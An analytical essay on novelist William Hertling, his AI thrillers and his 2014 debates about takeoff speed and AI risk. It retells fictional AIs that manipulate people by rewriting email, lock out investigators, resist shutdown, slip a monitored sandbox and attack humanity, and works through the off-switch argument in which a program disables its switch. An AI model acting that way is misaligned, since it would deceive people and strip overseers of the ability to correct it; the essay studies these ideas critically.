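# William Hertling on fiction as a way to communicate AI risk

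## Who Hertling is and why he writes thrillers about AI

William Hertling is an American computer programmer who writes science fiction about artificial intelligence (AI). He is best known for the Singularity series, four novels he self-published between 2011 and 2015, in which powerful AI grows out of ordinary software and people have to live alongside it. The books are near-future technothrillers, which are suspense novels set a few years ahead with plots that depend on technology that exists or nearly exists.

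Hertling came to fiction from the software industry. In *About*, the biography on his website, he says he first experienced online life in the bulletin-board era, when he wired seven phone lines into an Apple //e to run a chat system. He went through the graduate computer science program at the University of Arizona and founded the security software company Tripwire with Gene Kim. Later, at Hewlett-Packard, he built web services and ran the company's social media strategy.

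The Singularity novels move forward in steps of roughly ten years, which, as Hertling later remarked, turned them into a series of predictions:

- *Avogadro Corp* (2011): an email program that rewrites messages to make them more persuasive becomes a self-directed AI.
- *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012): strong AI evolves out of simpler software, and the new AIs form a society with values of its own.
- *The Last Firewall* (2013): in 2035 a nineteen-year-old woman is all that stands between a murderous AI and world domination, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *William Hertling, MSc, MBA*.
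- *The Turing Exception* (2015): after a nanotechnology disaster destroys Miami in 2043, governments clamp down on AI, and a splinter group of AIs sets out to take the Earth from humans.

Two later novels are about data and privacy. In *Kill Process* (2016), an analyst at a giant social network uses its data to hunt down domestic abusers. In *Kill Switch* (2018), the US government tries to stop a rival network whose privacy protections hinder surveillance.

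### The terms he uses

The singularity in the series title is a point at which machine intelligence changes the world so much that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Most accounts of how it might arrive begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hertling also calls strong AI. This is AI that can do the range of intellectual work a human can. People disagree about how fast AI would improve after that. In a hard takeoff, an AI improves itself from roughly human level to far beyond it within minutes, days or weeks, while in a soft takeoff, AGI improves and spreads gradually over years or decades.

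Hertling takes the term "existential risk" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Hertling points out that the Second World War, which killed about 4% of the world's population, falls well short of this definition.

### The lunchtime challenge

The idea for *Avogadro Corp* came from a lunch in the spring of 2009, when Hertling argued to a friend that ever faster processors make human-level AI inevitable. The friend replied that people would still have to write the program, and that people are not smart enough to create something as intelligent as themselves. He challenged Hertling to describe how such an AI could be born. Hertling answered with a scenario extrapolated from programming techniques he already knew, and the scenario became the novel. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2014), in *William Hertling*,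 adds that Hertling outlined the plot on "the proverbial paper-napkin". Hertling began writing in December, when a change in his employer's vacation policy gave him the whole month off. He finished the first draft at ten minutes to midnight on New Year's Eve.

The scenario answers that friend's objection rather well. The friend assumed that somebody has to design a human-level mind on purpose. In *Avogadro Corp* nobody does. Programmers build a narrow tool, one of them slips in a broad instruction, and the consequences go beyond what any of them planned. If the story is coherent, the limits of human designers do not rule out human-level AI. But a coherent story can only show that something is possible, not how likely it is, and a novelist chooses which steps to dwell on and which to hurry past. A sceptic would want to examine the step from a program that finds persuasive wording to one that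 pursues its own aims, and no plot can supply evidence for that step.

Hertling wrote down the lunchtime story for a Kickstarter campaign that he never launched. He had wanted to raise money for the book's copy-editing, layout and cover. In the draft, he promised technical readers realistic fiction and casual readers "easy-to-grasp explanations of how the science works". He found the draft in his account three years after publishing the book and posted it on his blog.

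His pitch never presents the book as a warning. The synopsis ends with the AI fostering peace agreements and steadying financial markets, and with the question of whether the heroes should even try to defeat it. One of the two endorsements came from Nathan Rutman, a software architect, who praised the way the book builds an AI piece by piece from available technology, which is the same idea as the lunchtime argument.

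Hertling tried to keep his fiction realistic. In SFFWorld's 2016 *Interview with William Hertling, author of Kill Process*, he described a personal rule of using only technology plausible for the period of the story, and admitted to one big violation. In *The Last Firewall*, he has nanotechnology rebuild a character in 2035, thirty years before he thought it likely, because he couldn't resist the idea.

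### The argument with Ramez Naam

By early 2014 Hertling was debating what people should be told about AI. Ramez Naam, who wrote the science fiction novels *Nexus* and *Crux*, had written two guest posts for the novelist Charles Stross's blog. One was titled "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", reversing the subtitle of Hertling's *Avogadro Corp*, "The Singularity Is Closer Than It Appears". Hertling published a friendly rebuttal in February.

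Naam thought a hard takeoff unlikely because each more intelligent version of an AI would be exponentially harder to create than the last. According to Hertling's summary, Naam also had three reasons to doubt that anyone would create human-like AGI at all. First, decades of theories had produced nothing that resembled sentience. Second, there was little incentive to build a sentient machine, since few people would want a self-driving car that might one day not feel like driving them. Third, a sentient machine would raise ethical problems, such as whether anyone may turn it off. Naam still expected a supercomputer able to simulate a human brain at full speed to be on the market by about 2035 to 2040.

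Hertling conceded that he did not expect a hard takeoff either, and he added his own argument that testing would slow self-improvement. Suppose the first AGI fills 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and another hour of checks that nothing else has broken. A single round of improvement would then take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years, and an AI that large leaves little computing capacity for running the tests in parallel.

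The two men disagreed about the soft takeoff. Software can be copied, so the best chess program soon runs on millions of machines, and Hertling expected the same of AGI. He took Moore's law to mean that computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, an AGI that needs 10,000 computers at first would need 100 ten years later and only one ten years after that. Within twenty years the world would have a civilisation of AGIs that think faster than people and have different motives, which Hertling already counts as a singularity.

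Hertling does not mention that the same arithmetic undermines his case against a hard takeoff, since a slow start could still be followed by a fast finish. An AGI that fits on one machine could use thousands of others to test its ideas in parallel, and a round of testing that once took 1.4 years would take twelve hours.

Hertling's answers to Naam's three doubts vary in strength. To the first, which resembles the one his friend had raised over lunch, he replied that nature evolved sentience without any theory of how to do it. He also compared AI to aviation, where people built gliders for nearly a century before engines made powered flight practical. On incentives, he pointed to the billions of dollars going into AGI and brain research, and to the usefulness of software that shows initiative. Even Google Maps, he wrote, has an "opinion" about the best route. But Google Maps isn't sentient,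 so the example shows demand for software that pursues goals and hardly answers Naam's point about machines with minds of their own. Hertling accepted the ethical problems but observed that similar ones had not stopped anyone from building nuclear bombs.

He admired Naam's non-fiction book *Infinite Resource* because it gives readers hope and evidence that technology can solve the problems they face. But he found the argument that the singularity is far off "problematic because it denies the possibility of problems facing us". A society with that mindset, he wrote, is less likely to examine progress in AI or take steps to reduce the risks of AGI. If people could agree on "even just a modest possibility", more discussion of safety and more investment in it might follow.

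This fails to rebut Naam's claim about how hard AGI is and how soon it might come, because the claim's effect on the public has no bearing on whether it is true. If AGI really were a century away, people would have good reason to relax. Hertling's reasoning would also excuse exaggerating any danger if doing so led to useful precautions. He does not account for the harm warnings can do, such as diverting money to the wrong problem or, after a few false alarms, making people stop listening. He also offers no evidence that people prepare less when they hear that AGI is far off, though that is a reasonable guess.

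Hertling had most of what he needed for a better argument. He began his reply by comparing the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known quantities, and said he was only proposing different values from Naam's. He ended it by granting that the singularity might be a hundred years away instead of twenty or thirty. If neither man can be confident about the date, a sensible policy has to account for early dates as well as the most likely one. Someone who gives AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving within thirty years can agree with Naam that it will probably take longer and still want safety research to begin now, because such research is slow, and cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. Hertling made much the same point that November, when he compared waiting for strong AI before discussing its risks to waiting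 to build asteroid defences until an asteroid is clearly on its way.

On this reading, Hertling is objecting to the inference from "probably not soon" to "no need to prepare", which is a bad inference whatever the true date. It is doubtful that Naam made it, since none of the three points in Hertling's own summary amounts to it.

### Barrat, Musk and a survey

In his reply to Naam, Hertling refers the reader twice to *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, once for the money going into AGI and once for the risks. Scientific American's reviewer wrote that concern about AI as humanity's defining issue had until then been mostly confined to science fiction and a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts, and that Barrat set out the case in plain language.

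Barrat's *Our Final Invention* seems to have mattered to Hertling. When he and Danaylov first talked, in November 2013, they discussed Stross's novel *Accelerando* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Danaylov (2015), in *William Hertling*, lists the impact of *Our Final Invention* among the topics of their second conversation, along with a kill switch for the internet and other ways to make AI less dangerous, though the first conversation had also touched on whether an AI apocalypse was plausible. Hertling did not adopt Barrat's darkest conclusion. Barrat argues in a later book, as Publishers Weekly's *The Intelligence Explosion* summarises it, that a superintelligence will probably take steps to destroy humanity. In 2014, Hertling thought extermination by robots was hardly worth discussing compared with likelier and duller failures.

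In the autumn of 2014 Elon Musk compared AI to summoning a demon, and many people ridiculed him for it. Hertling defended him, writing that almost all research effort was going into creating AI and very little into reducing its risks, so it was "a very good thing" for someone as visible as Musk to talk about them. He had also noticed that people who deny any risk from AI often turn out, when pressed, to be denying only that a superintelligence built from existing technology will wipe out humanity with killer robots. He suggested opening with the broader question of whether future AI might cause death, manipulation or other harm, by design or by accident, and what could make that less likely. This is sound advice, because people who disagree about killer robots can still agree that a software fault could leave a city without heating in winter.

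That November Hertling also wrote a nine-question survey of people's views on the risks, benefits and likely development of AI. It took less than six minutes to fill in, and he asked readers to share it on Twitter and Facebook. One respondent, who signed as Calum, complained that he could not tell whether the questions were about AI or AGI, so he had answered some about AI and most of the rest about AGI. He also wanted an option between "very unlikely" and "very likely". Hertling does not appear to have published any results. They would have been hard to interpret, because the questions were ambiguous and the sample came largely from people who followed him or his friends.

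Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) now provides better figures, with 57% of Americans rating the risks of AI for society as high and 25% rating the benefits as high. People who took a negative view most often said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, which is closer to the concerns of *Kill Process* than to those of any of the Singularity novels.

### Did he set out to warn people?

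Hertling does not say in his blog posts about AI risk or in the SFFWorld interview that he wrote novels to make non-technical readers see a danger he had seen. The Kickstarter text does show that he wanted casual readers to follow the science, and his 2014 posts show that he wanted the public to take AI risk seriously. But those posts are about public debate, and in one of them he wrote that he did not believe the danger would come as armed robots, "despite the fiction I write".

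The dates also suggest that Hertling had more than one motive. He had published three of the four Singularity novels by August 2013, before he wrote any of these posts. Only the fourth, *The Turing Exception*, dates from the same period as the posts. He began it in November 2013 on a train to Seattle, where he was going to see Naam and the novelist Greg Bear, and finished the rough draft the following summer. He started the series to win an argument about plausibility, and his stated concern with risk came later, when most of the series was in print.

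His working habits fit this order of events. Hertling does not outline his books. He tried it once and lost interest as soon as he knew how the book ended, because he writes to find out what will happen. A writer who works like that can end up with a cautionary tale, but he is unlikely to have started from the caution. When Hertling did have a message in mind, he was open about it. He said he wrote *Kill Switch* partly to reduce the stigma around unconventional relationships and to draw connections between privacy, risk and personal freedom.

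### The break after 2018

Hertling stopped writing after *Kill Switch*. From 2009 to 2018 he had combined a full-time job, raising children and what he called a full-time writing career, and his books never earned enough for him to give up the job. He later wrote on his blog that he was "thrilled to return to writing" and was working on a new book. The post is undated, but his next one mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so 2023 is a fair guess. In August 2026 his website still showed no new novel.

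## The scenarios in the novels and the risks Hertling thinks likely

*Avogadro Corp* sets the lunchtime argument at a thinly disguised Google, where a developer named David Ryan leads a project called ELOPe, an email language optimisation program. ELOPe searches stored mail for how each recipient has responded to different wording, then suggests changes that make a new message more likely to get the sender what they want. In the pilot test it works even on members of the project team, who know the software has altered what they are reading, according to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), a review by the programmer John Walker.

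### How ELOPe gets loose

Hertling sorts the book's technology into real, under research and invented in a blog post, and ELOPe's language optimisation is the only item he marks "Made Up". Related technology did exist. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 through statistical analysis of text, and Hertling had competed for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to improve film recommendations. To explain what was missing, he quotes Jacob Perkins, chief technology officer of Weotta, who split ELOPe's job into three parts. Software libraries could already help programmers identify an email's topic and generate text. The hard part was learning which wording had produced the best outcomes. Perkins thought that would take massive amounts of training data checked by people. He also thought it would take a separate language model for each group of similar people on each topic,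 because people differ, so a thousand topics with fifty groups each would need 50,000 models.

ELOPe uses thousands of times more servers than any other project at Avogadro, and David has hidden this from the executives. The plot starts when a vice-president finds out and gives the team two weeks to fix the problem or lose the servers.

They can't fix it. A few days before the deadline, David adds a hidden directive telling ELOPe to maximise the project's success. He also lets it filter the company's email and secretly rewrite any message that mentions ELOPe. In 2011 any competent programmer could have written software to alter mail in transit, but nobody had a program that could work out that a project succeeds when it has more servers, that one executive stands in the way, and that a series of messages to other people might get round him. Hertling's list of technologies omits this kind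 of planning, though the planning is a bigger invention than the persuasive wording.

At first David gets what he wanted. The project receives 5,000 servers from other divisions, along with experts in high-performance computing. Hertling based this part on his own working life. From 2003 to 2011 all his colleagues were in other places, and managers announced many decisions by email. He describes how ELOPe could exploit that when a manager is about to go on holiday. ELOPe writes to an employee in the manager's name, explains a decision and asks the employee to handle any questions. It then sends everyone else a message announcing the decision and naming that employee as the contact. The employee is real and believes the story, so anyone who checks gets a confident answer. Some Google staff told Hertling the trick would work less well at Google, because they settled much more in person.

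ELOPe then starts protecting itself. It commissions software that lets it operate other programs by email. This technology was real; a service called www4mail had apparently connected email to the web since 1998. People who look too closely at the project lose access to their accounts, and David's chief architect, Mike Williams, makes a futile trip to Wisconsin just when David needs him. When David tries to remove his directive, he finds that he no longer can, as Wayland (2012) recounts in a review for the Libertarian Futurist Society. ELOPe has also ordered upgrades and weapons for the company's offshore data centres. Google had filed a patent for floating data centres in 2007, and armed robots roughly like those Hertling had in mind were already on the market.

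Gene Keyes, an auditor who distrusts computers and keeps everything on paper, is the first person to assemble the evidence. His records are the only ones ELOPe cannot edit. Howitt (2019), in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, a series that assesses books for security professionals, considers the novel's strength to be how little effort it takes to fool people into working for a machine. He recognised all of ELOPe's techniques as social engineering, attacks that trick people instead of breaking software. The middle of the book is therefore its most believable part, because human fraudsters had already shown that the methods work.

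By the end, ELOPe seems to be behind the peace agreements and the steadier markets. The heroes struggle to decide whether to destroy it because they can see the results but not its motive. ELOPe may care about people, or it may keep the world stable only because stability is good for Avogadro's revenue and so for the project, in which case the peace will last only as long as it is useful. Either way, nobody can correct ELOPe if it makes a mistake.

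### Why almost any goal leads to more servers

None of this requires ELOPe to feel fear or ambition. Hertling came across the general argument in Barrat's *Our Final Invention* and noted that similar themes run through all his own novels. An AI whose only goal is to play chess will play better with more computing power and cannot play if it is switched off. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell likewise argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its assigned task.

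Suppose a chess program has a 60% chance of winning a tournament if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance that someone turns it off first. Its overall chance of winning is 54%. Disabling its off switch would raise that to 60%, so a program that picks whichever action makes winning most likely will disable it.

This works only if the program understands that it has a switch, can interfere with it and has no goal that weighs against doing so. A chess program that considers only moves on the board does not meet these conditions, however well it plays. Designers can also set a time limit on a task or penalise interference, though they have to specify these limits correctly. The claim about "almost any goal" therefore applies to systems that plan broadly in the world, and it is little help in predicting how soon anyone will build one.

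*Avogadro Corp* is an easy case for the argument. When the ELOPe project is about to fail for lack of servers, David tells ELOPe to make the project succeed. Shutting ELOPe down would by definition be a failure, so his instruction is close to an order to survive. The chess example is more troubling, because nobody who wants a good chess program is asking for one that resists being turned off.

Hertling found a milder version of ELOPe at his day job. His team was building a web service that ran sequences of tasks by calling other web services. New code that passed its first tests already went live automatically, and the team wanted to automate the later rounds of testing too. Their cloud provider did not offer software for adding servers when demand rose, so they also had to write their own. Then they realised that testing, deploying and scaling all meant calling web services, which their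 product already did, so the logical solution was to let it test, deploy and scale itself. Hertling thought this was "an awful lot like" the resource control in Barrat's book.

Hertling's service only partly resembles ELOPe. It would add servers because its programmers had told it to when traffic increased, and it would have no view about whether it ought to exist. But the example shows a way for software to get control of its hardware that the novel leaves out. ELOPe has to trick people into giving it that control, whereas Hertling's team was about to hand it over on purpose to save themselves some work.

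### The three later novels

The danger in *A.I. Apocalypse* is self-replicating software. Russian gangsters force a student, Leon Tsarev, to write a virus, and he designs one that evolves and copies useful code from the machines it infects. While he sleeps, it stops phones, vehicles and utilities, and New York begins to burn because the fire engines cannot move. According to Fourmilab's plot summary, all this happens before the virus becomes intelligent, and its descendants later trade with one another and go to war. In reality, two researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas had built a virus that assembled itself from existing code. In a blog post filed under *The Last Firewall*, Hertling says it is probably not reasonable for such viruses to evolve into intelligent beings so quickly, but he thinks they eventually will.

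*The Last Firewall* is about a safety system that works on every AI except one. By 2035 the strongest AIs are a thousand times more intelligent than people. An Institute for Applied Ethics licenses them, and each depends on its reputation among its peers, as Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2016) describes. Hertling (2015), in *The Technology Behind The Last Firewall Part I*, adds that they run in a monitored layer of software that keeps them away from the hardware. An AI named Adam gets around the restrictions. The heroine, Catherine Matthews, can fight him because she can also bypass the safeguards, through a childhood medical implant that predates the standard design and lets her reach the lowest levels of the network. The system also faces political opposition, since half the population is unemployed and lives on a guaranteed income, and an anti-AI party is protesting in the streets.

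In *The Turing Exception*, controls on AI help cause the war. The United States has restricted AI after the events of the previous book, and after the Miami disaster governments limit every AI in the world to a fraction of its former intelligence. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) describes how XOR, an underground group of AIs, keeps running simulations of whether AI is more likely to survive if it attacks or waits, and attacks when the simulations favor attacking. XOR is making the same calculation as the chess program does about the switch, but XOR is able to fight. This is a real problem for anyone designing controls, because a restriction can make AI hostile without making it harmless. But the story assumes AIs that already value their own survival and are powerful enough to threaten humanity, and a society might reasonably have restricted its AIs before they reached that point.

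### What Hertling worried about in 2014

In early November 2014, Hertling listed five sources of danger while defending Elon Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon. Most have a loose counterpart in the novels, shown in the last column.

| Source of danger | Hertling's example | Closest event in the novels |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | A bug shuts down the power grid | Leon's virus stops vehicles and utilities |
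| Unintended side effects | A mining robot harvests the foundations of buildings | ELOPe takes over a company to save one project |
| Complex interactions | Trading programs nearly bring down financial markets | Leon's viruses trade, then fight |
| Deliberate decisions by AI | An AI decides that humans threaten it, or is vengeful | XOR attacks |
| Human misuse | Terrorists use nanotechnology that AI made possible | Gangsters force Leon to write the virus |

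Hertling wrote that accidents and complex interactions had already happened, and that neither needs human-level AI. AI differs from older technology in speed and scale. A bad decision by a doctor might affect a few dozen patients, while the same decision by an AI installed in every hospital could affect hundreds of thousands. A financial crash could be over before anyone noticed it had begun. The hospital example depends on every hospital running the same software. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may catch them, but copies of one program all make the same mistake. However, a single correction can also reach every copy.

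A few days later, in *Talking About AI Risks* (2014), Hertling turned to the risks he thought most likely. He asked how many people would freeze if homes lost their heating one winter. Cities hold about three days of food, so he asked what people would eat if driverless lorries with no manual controls stopped. He also asked how long people could last if computers ran the pumping stations and the water stopped. He thought most of the deliberate attacks people imagine seem "silly or unlikely" compared with such failures. His examples of deliberate attacks included robot war, assassination, extortion and manipulating people by controlling the information they see. The last of these is roughly the plot of *Avogadro Corp*. He still took manipulation seriously, adding that losing free will would be "pretty bad too".

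He went further and said that a superintelligence killing everyone with robots hardly seemed worth discussing. But an unlikely harm can still be worth discussing if it is large enough. Suppose a heating failure that kills a million people has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and human extinction has a one-in-a-thousand chance. With eight billion people alive, the first accounts for 100,000 expected deaths and the second for eight million. These probabilities are made up, and Hertling gives none of his own. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion would agree with him.

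He also ties extinction too closely to robots. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, locate the danger in deploying, perhaps irreversibly, an optimiser more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. It need not be conscious or malevolent, and their description doesn't require it to use robots. An AI trying to get rid of people could turn off the heating and the water, so Hertling's dull failures are also methods it might choose.

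### Armed robots, "despite the fiction I write"

Hertling said he did not believe the danger would come as armed robots, "despite the fiction I write". His novels contain many of them. ELOPe uses them to guard its data centres, and in *The Last Firewall* Catherine fires a rocket at a military combat robot from inside a bar.

A thriller needs an opponent, and a failed pumping station would not make a good one. This matters because Hertling doesn't offer the books purely as entertainment. He says that he makes all the technology as plausible as possible, and he subtitled the first novel "The Singularity Is Closer Than It Appears". Readers who trust him about floating data centres therefore have some reason to trust him about the robots on their decks.

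Hertling's notes on what is real and what he made up let a reader check the components of a plot, but a plot made of plausible components can still be very improbable. If a story needs ten things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 11%. The notes also don't identify which dangers Hertling himself expected, so readers would have had to find his blog to learn that.

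The novels are a better guide to how things might go wrong than to what the disaster would look like. David's careless instruction illustrates an unintended side effect well, even if the armed barges are implausible. In *A.I. Apocalypse*, Hertling also creates suspense from the failures he considered likely. The first catastrophe is a city where nothing works, caused by machines that are not yet intelligent enough to intend harm.

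### The arithmetic of a takeoff

Events in the novels also move much faster than Hertling expected them to in reality. Leon's virus halts most of the world's technology overnight and soon becomes intelligent, but in his reply to Naam that same year, Hertling argued against a hard takeoff. He estimated that a round of improvement would take 1.4 years, assuming the AI tests 1,000 ideas one at a time, at 12 hours each.

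The result depends on the assumption that the developers run one test at a time. Hertling assumed this because he expected the first AGI to be very large, but if the developers could run 100 tests at once, the round would take five days.

He also doesn't say how much each round achieves, so his figure of 1.4 years is compatible with either rapid acceleration or a slowdown. If each round let the AI complete the next in half the time, the eighth would take only four days, and all the rounds after the first would together take no longer than the first. If each round were twice as hard as the last, which is closer to Naam's view, the second would take almost three years and the third more than five.

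AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, and the assumption about parallel tests no longer holds up well. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, but running one copy takes a small fraction of them, so a laboratory can run many copies as researchers at the same time. Those copies still have to share the chips that run their experiments. Researchers save time by trying ideas on small models first, but some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and training a large one takes far longer than Hertling's ten hours. The delay he predicted therefore remains, but it now comes more from the chips and time that experiments require than from the size of the AI. An AI that chose experiments better would shorten it.

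In Hertling's soft takeoff, the number of computers an AGI needs falls from 10,000 to 100 in ten years and to one in twenty. This depends on the computing power of hardware growing by 59% a year. When Hertling checked the trend himself, he found slower rates. He used 47% for his own long-term predictions, and at that rate the AGI would need about 210 computers after ten years and five after twenty. A published list of processor speeds showed growth of only 9% a year between 2008 and 2013, at which rate the AGI would still need about 1,800 computers after twenty years. Hertling had reason to distrust the 9% because the list left out some fast processors, and including one of them raised the figure to 31%. Even at 31%, the AGI would need 45 computers after twenty years instead of the one he had predicted.

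He also assumed that AGI would spread by shrinking until it could run on ordinary computers. Better software can reduce the number of computers an AI needs even when hardware improves slowly, although developers have often used such gains to build larger models. But most people now reach the strongest models over the internet, from data centres that run many copies at once, so an AGI could be in use everywhere, even on phones, long before it could run on a single computer.

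## Comparing the fiction with what happened

Soon after *Avogadro Corp* came out, readers began emailing Hertling whenever AI or some other technology from his novels turned up in the news. At first he blogged about each match. By June 2018 he had stopped, explaining in *Tech Developments* that "lately there are too many to keep up with" (Hertling, 2018). Instead he posted a batch from the previous few months, mostly tweets from readers and friends.

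The batch has eleven headings. Four are about Facebook, which readers compared with Tomo, the giant social network in *Kill Process*. Others range from people kicking delivery robots to a cheap way to imitate a mobile phone mast. Only two concern software that uses language, as ELOPe does, and both are about Google products.

### Data centres in boxes, on barges and under the sea

Hertling counts data centres in shipping containers among the matches, but Google had them at least two years before *Avogadro Corp* appeared. Willison's *2nd April 2009* (2009) reported that Google had just revealed it kept servers in standard shipping containers, with 1,160 in each. By 2013 Google had gone back to ordinary halls with rows of servers, according to Data Center Knowledge's *The Barge Mystery* (2013).

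Floating data centres have a similar history. Hertling took the idea from Google's patent application, and it was well known by the time he published the novel. Time magazine had named it one of the best inventions of 2008, according to Scientific American's *Is Google building a hulking floating data center in SF Bay?* In October 2013 a four-storey structure made of containers appeared on a barge in San Francisco Bay, and there was a nearly identical one in Portland, Maine. The news site CNET was almost certain that Google was building the San Francisco structure and quoted an expert who thought it was a data centre.

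Google's barges looked like the closest match yet to Hertling's fiction. In *Google's Floating Data Centers*, Hertling (2013) shared the news but wondered why a data centre would need windows, and guessed that the structure might be temporary housing. He added that there was no word yet on whether Google would arm the barges with autonomous fighting robots. He was right to doubt that they were data centres. Google said it was considering a space where people could learn about new technology, and Fortune's *Mysterious Google barge destined for the scrap yard* (2014) reports that the company had planned floating luxury showrooms. A barge company bought the barge in Maine, and its 63 containers were headed for scrap.

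Microsoft did put a data centre in the sea, a sealed cylinder of servers that it lowered to the seabed off Orkney in Scotland in June 2018. One reader tweeted that he hadn't considered that technology companies might read *Avogadro Corp* and "see it as a goddamn tutorial". The resemblance is mostly in where the servers are. In the novel, the barges matter because ELOPe has ordered weapons for them, which makes it hard for anyone to switch it off. Microsoft wanted to know whether seawater would cool servers cheaply and whether sealed machines would break down less often. It raised the cylinder in 2020 and later said it was building no more of them.

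### Smart Reply and "I love you"

The first product to resemble ELOPe itself arrived in November 2015, the year in which Hertling set *Avogadro Corp*. Google's Smart Reply read an incoming email and suggested three short replies, which the user could edit and send. Hertling wrote that it was "not exactly ELOPe, but definitely getting closer all the time". A reader commented that Google only had to give it the emails stored at the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah "and we're pretty much there!"

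Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that the feature used two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. One took in the email a word at a time and turned it into a list of numbers that captured the gist, so that "Are you free tomorrow?" and "Does tomorrow work for you?" produced similar lists. The other used that list to write a reply, also a word at a time. Google trained the networks only to predict the replies people were likely to send. Its privacy rules required the researchers to do this without reading the emails.

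The prototype's three suggestions were often the same reply reworded, such as "How about tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow." Google dealt with this by adding a system that grouped replies by meaning, so that it could offer three different ones. The prototype also suggested "I love you" in answer to almost anything. People send that phrase very often, so it was a likely reply whenever no other stood out.

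To fix this, the engineers adjusted each reply's probability for how common the reply was in general. In an example with invented numbers, a colleague emails to ask for a report by Friday, and the network gives "I love you" a 2% chance and "You'll have it Thursday" a 1% chance, so "I love you" ranks first. But if "I love you" makes up 4% of all replies and "You'll have it Thursday" only 0.01%, dividing each reply's chance by its overall share gives scores of 0.5 and 100. The sensible reply now ranks first because it is far more likely after this message than after others.

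The fault in Google's prototype is a small, real case of something Hertling wrote about, although Higginbotham (2015), in *Google's New AI Will Reply to Your Emails*, joked that the AI was apparently the opposite of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Google Research points out that the prototype did exactly what its engineers had trained it to do. They had trained it to suggest likely replies when they wanted useful ones, much as David asks ELOPe for success without saying what it may do to achieve it. But a bad suggestion from Smart Reply did nothing unless the user sent it.

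Adding the agency's emails, as the reader wanted, would have made Smart Reply better at guessing what people write, but it would not have given the program a goal. ELOPe also has to learn what people's messages achieve, whereas Smart Reply's training did not reward it for getting a meeting moved or a budget approved. Smart Reply also could not plan a series of messages or send one by itself. It therefore had no goal that extra servers or avoiding shutdown would help it reach.

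### Smart Compose and the telephone

Google announced two more candidates in May 2018. Smart Compose finishes a user's sentences as they type an email, and Hertling introduced it as "Google's ELOPe, er, I mean 'smart compose'". It is closer to the novel than Smart Reply in one way, since ELOPe also works on messages the user is writing. But Smart Compose works best when it offers the words the user was about to type, while ELOPe is valuable only when its wording differs from what the user would have written.

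The other was a version of Google's voice assistant that could phone a restaurant or hair salon and make a booking in a human-sounding voice. Hertling asked on Twitter, "Will the GoogleIO assistant request more computing resources and upgrade itself?" He was joking, but the assistant had more in common with ELOPe than either email feature did. It had a goal, it adapted what it said to the answers it got, and in Google's demonstration the person who answered seemed not to know the caller was a machine. But its goal ended with the phone call, and making bookings gave it no way to obtain servers.

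### What readers had no reason to send

Readers sent Hertling examples of real events that resembled his books, but they had no reason to write to him about fictional events that hadn't happened, such as an email program taking over a company. The length of his list is therefore very little evidence of how accurate the books are. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the way the examples were collected determines what they seem to show.

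It also explains why readers might find more matches each year even if the novels aren't getting more accurate. If a novel contains 100 technical details, and each has a 5% chance each year of resembling something in the news, readers will find about five matches a year. By mid-2018 Hertling had published five novels for adults, which would produce about 25 matches a year on these made-up figures. Readers would also find more matches if the novels gained a larger audience or if news coverage of technology grew.

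Hertling and his readers also decided what counted as a match after seeing the news. In the summer of 2013 he wrote that "stuff keeps coming true before I can get the books out". He was responding to Elon Musk's promise to reveal the hyperloop, a very fast transport system. *The Last Firewall* has a train that crosses the United States through a partial vacuum at 3,000 miles an hour. Musk's proposed trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in under half an hour would require about 700 miles an hour. More importantly, Musk had only announced an idea, and no hyperloop has since opened to passengers.

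An Amazon reviewer complained that *A.I. Apocalypse* had failed to foresee Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a tiny built-in screen. Hertling answered that Glass hadn't been invented when he wrote the manuscript, and that he wasn't sure it was the future. Google has since stopped selling Glass, which makes the omission look less like a failed prediction.

A better test would be to list what a novel describes before the year in which it is set, then score the whole list. Hertling made this partly possible by saying that *A.I. Apocalypse* takes place in 2025. Cars in the book must have a system that stops them from hitting people, and in 2013 he thought such a requirement could arrive within ten years. The European Union phased in compulsory automatic braking on new cars between 2022 and 2026, so he was very nearly right. The book's main event, computer viruses evolving into a civilisation,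 did not happen, though he had not expected it so soon.

### Forecasts with dates on them

Hertling also made explicit forecasts on his blog, which are easier to score. Hertling (2013), in *How to Predict the Future*, describes a spreadsheet in which he had recorded the speed, storage and size of the computers he owned for almost twenty years. He ignored software, projected the hardware trend forward and asked when it would be good enough for a given invention. He forecast streaming video this way in the mid-1990s, and his friend Gene Kim laughed at the forecast. He assumed a small picture of 320 by 200 pixels, at one byte per pixel and 16 frames a second, with the data compressed to a fifth of its size. That requires a connection of about 1.6 megabits a second, which his trend reached in 2005, and YouTube arrived in February of that year.

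The forecasts below are ones whose outcome he did not yet know when he posted them.

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The last magnetic hard drive leaves the factory | 2016 | Missed |
| Virtually all professional driving jobs disappear | 2025 to 2030 | Open until 2030 |
| A general-purpose computer is small enough to implant in a brain | 2030 | Open |
| Massive data centres are obsolete | 2034 | Open |
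| A computer can simulate human-level intelligence | 2024 to 2050 | Open, and people disagree about what would count |

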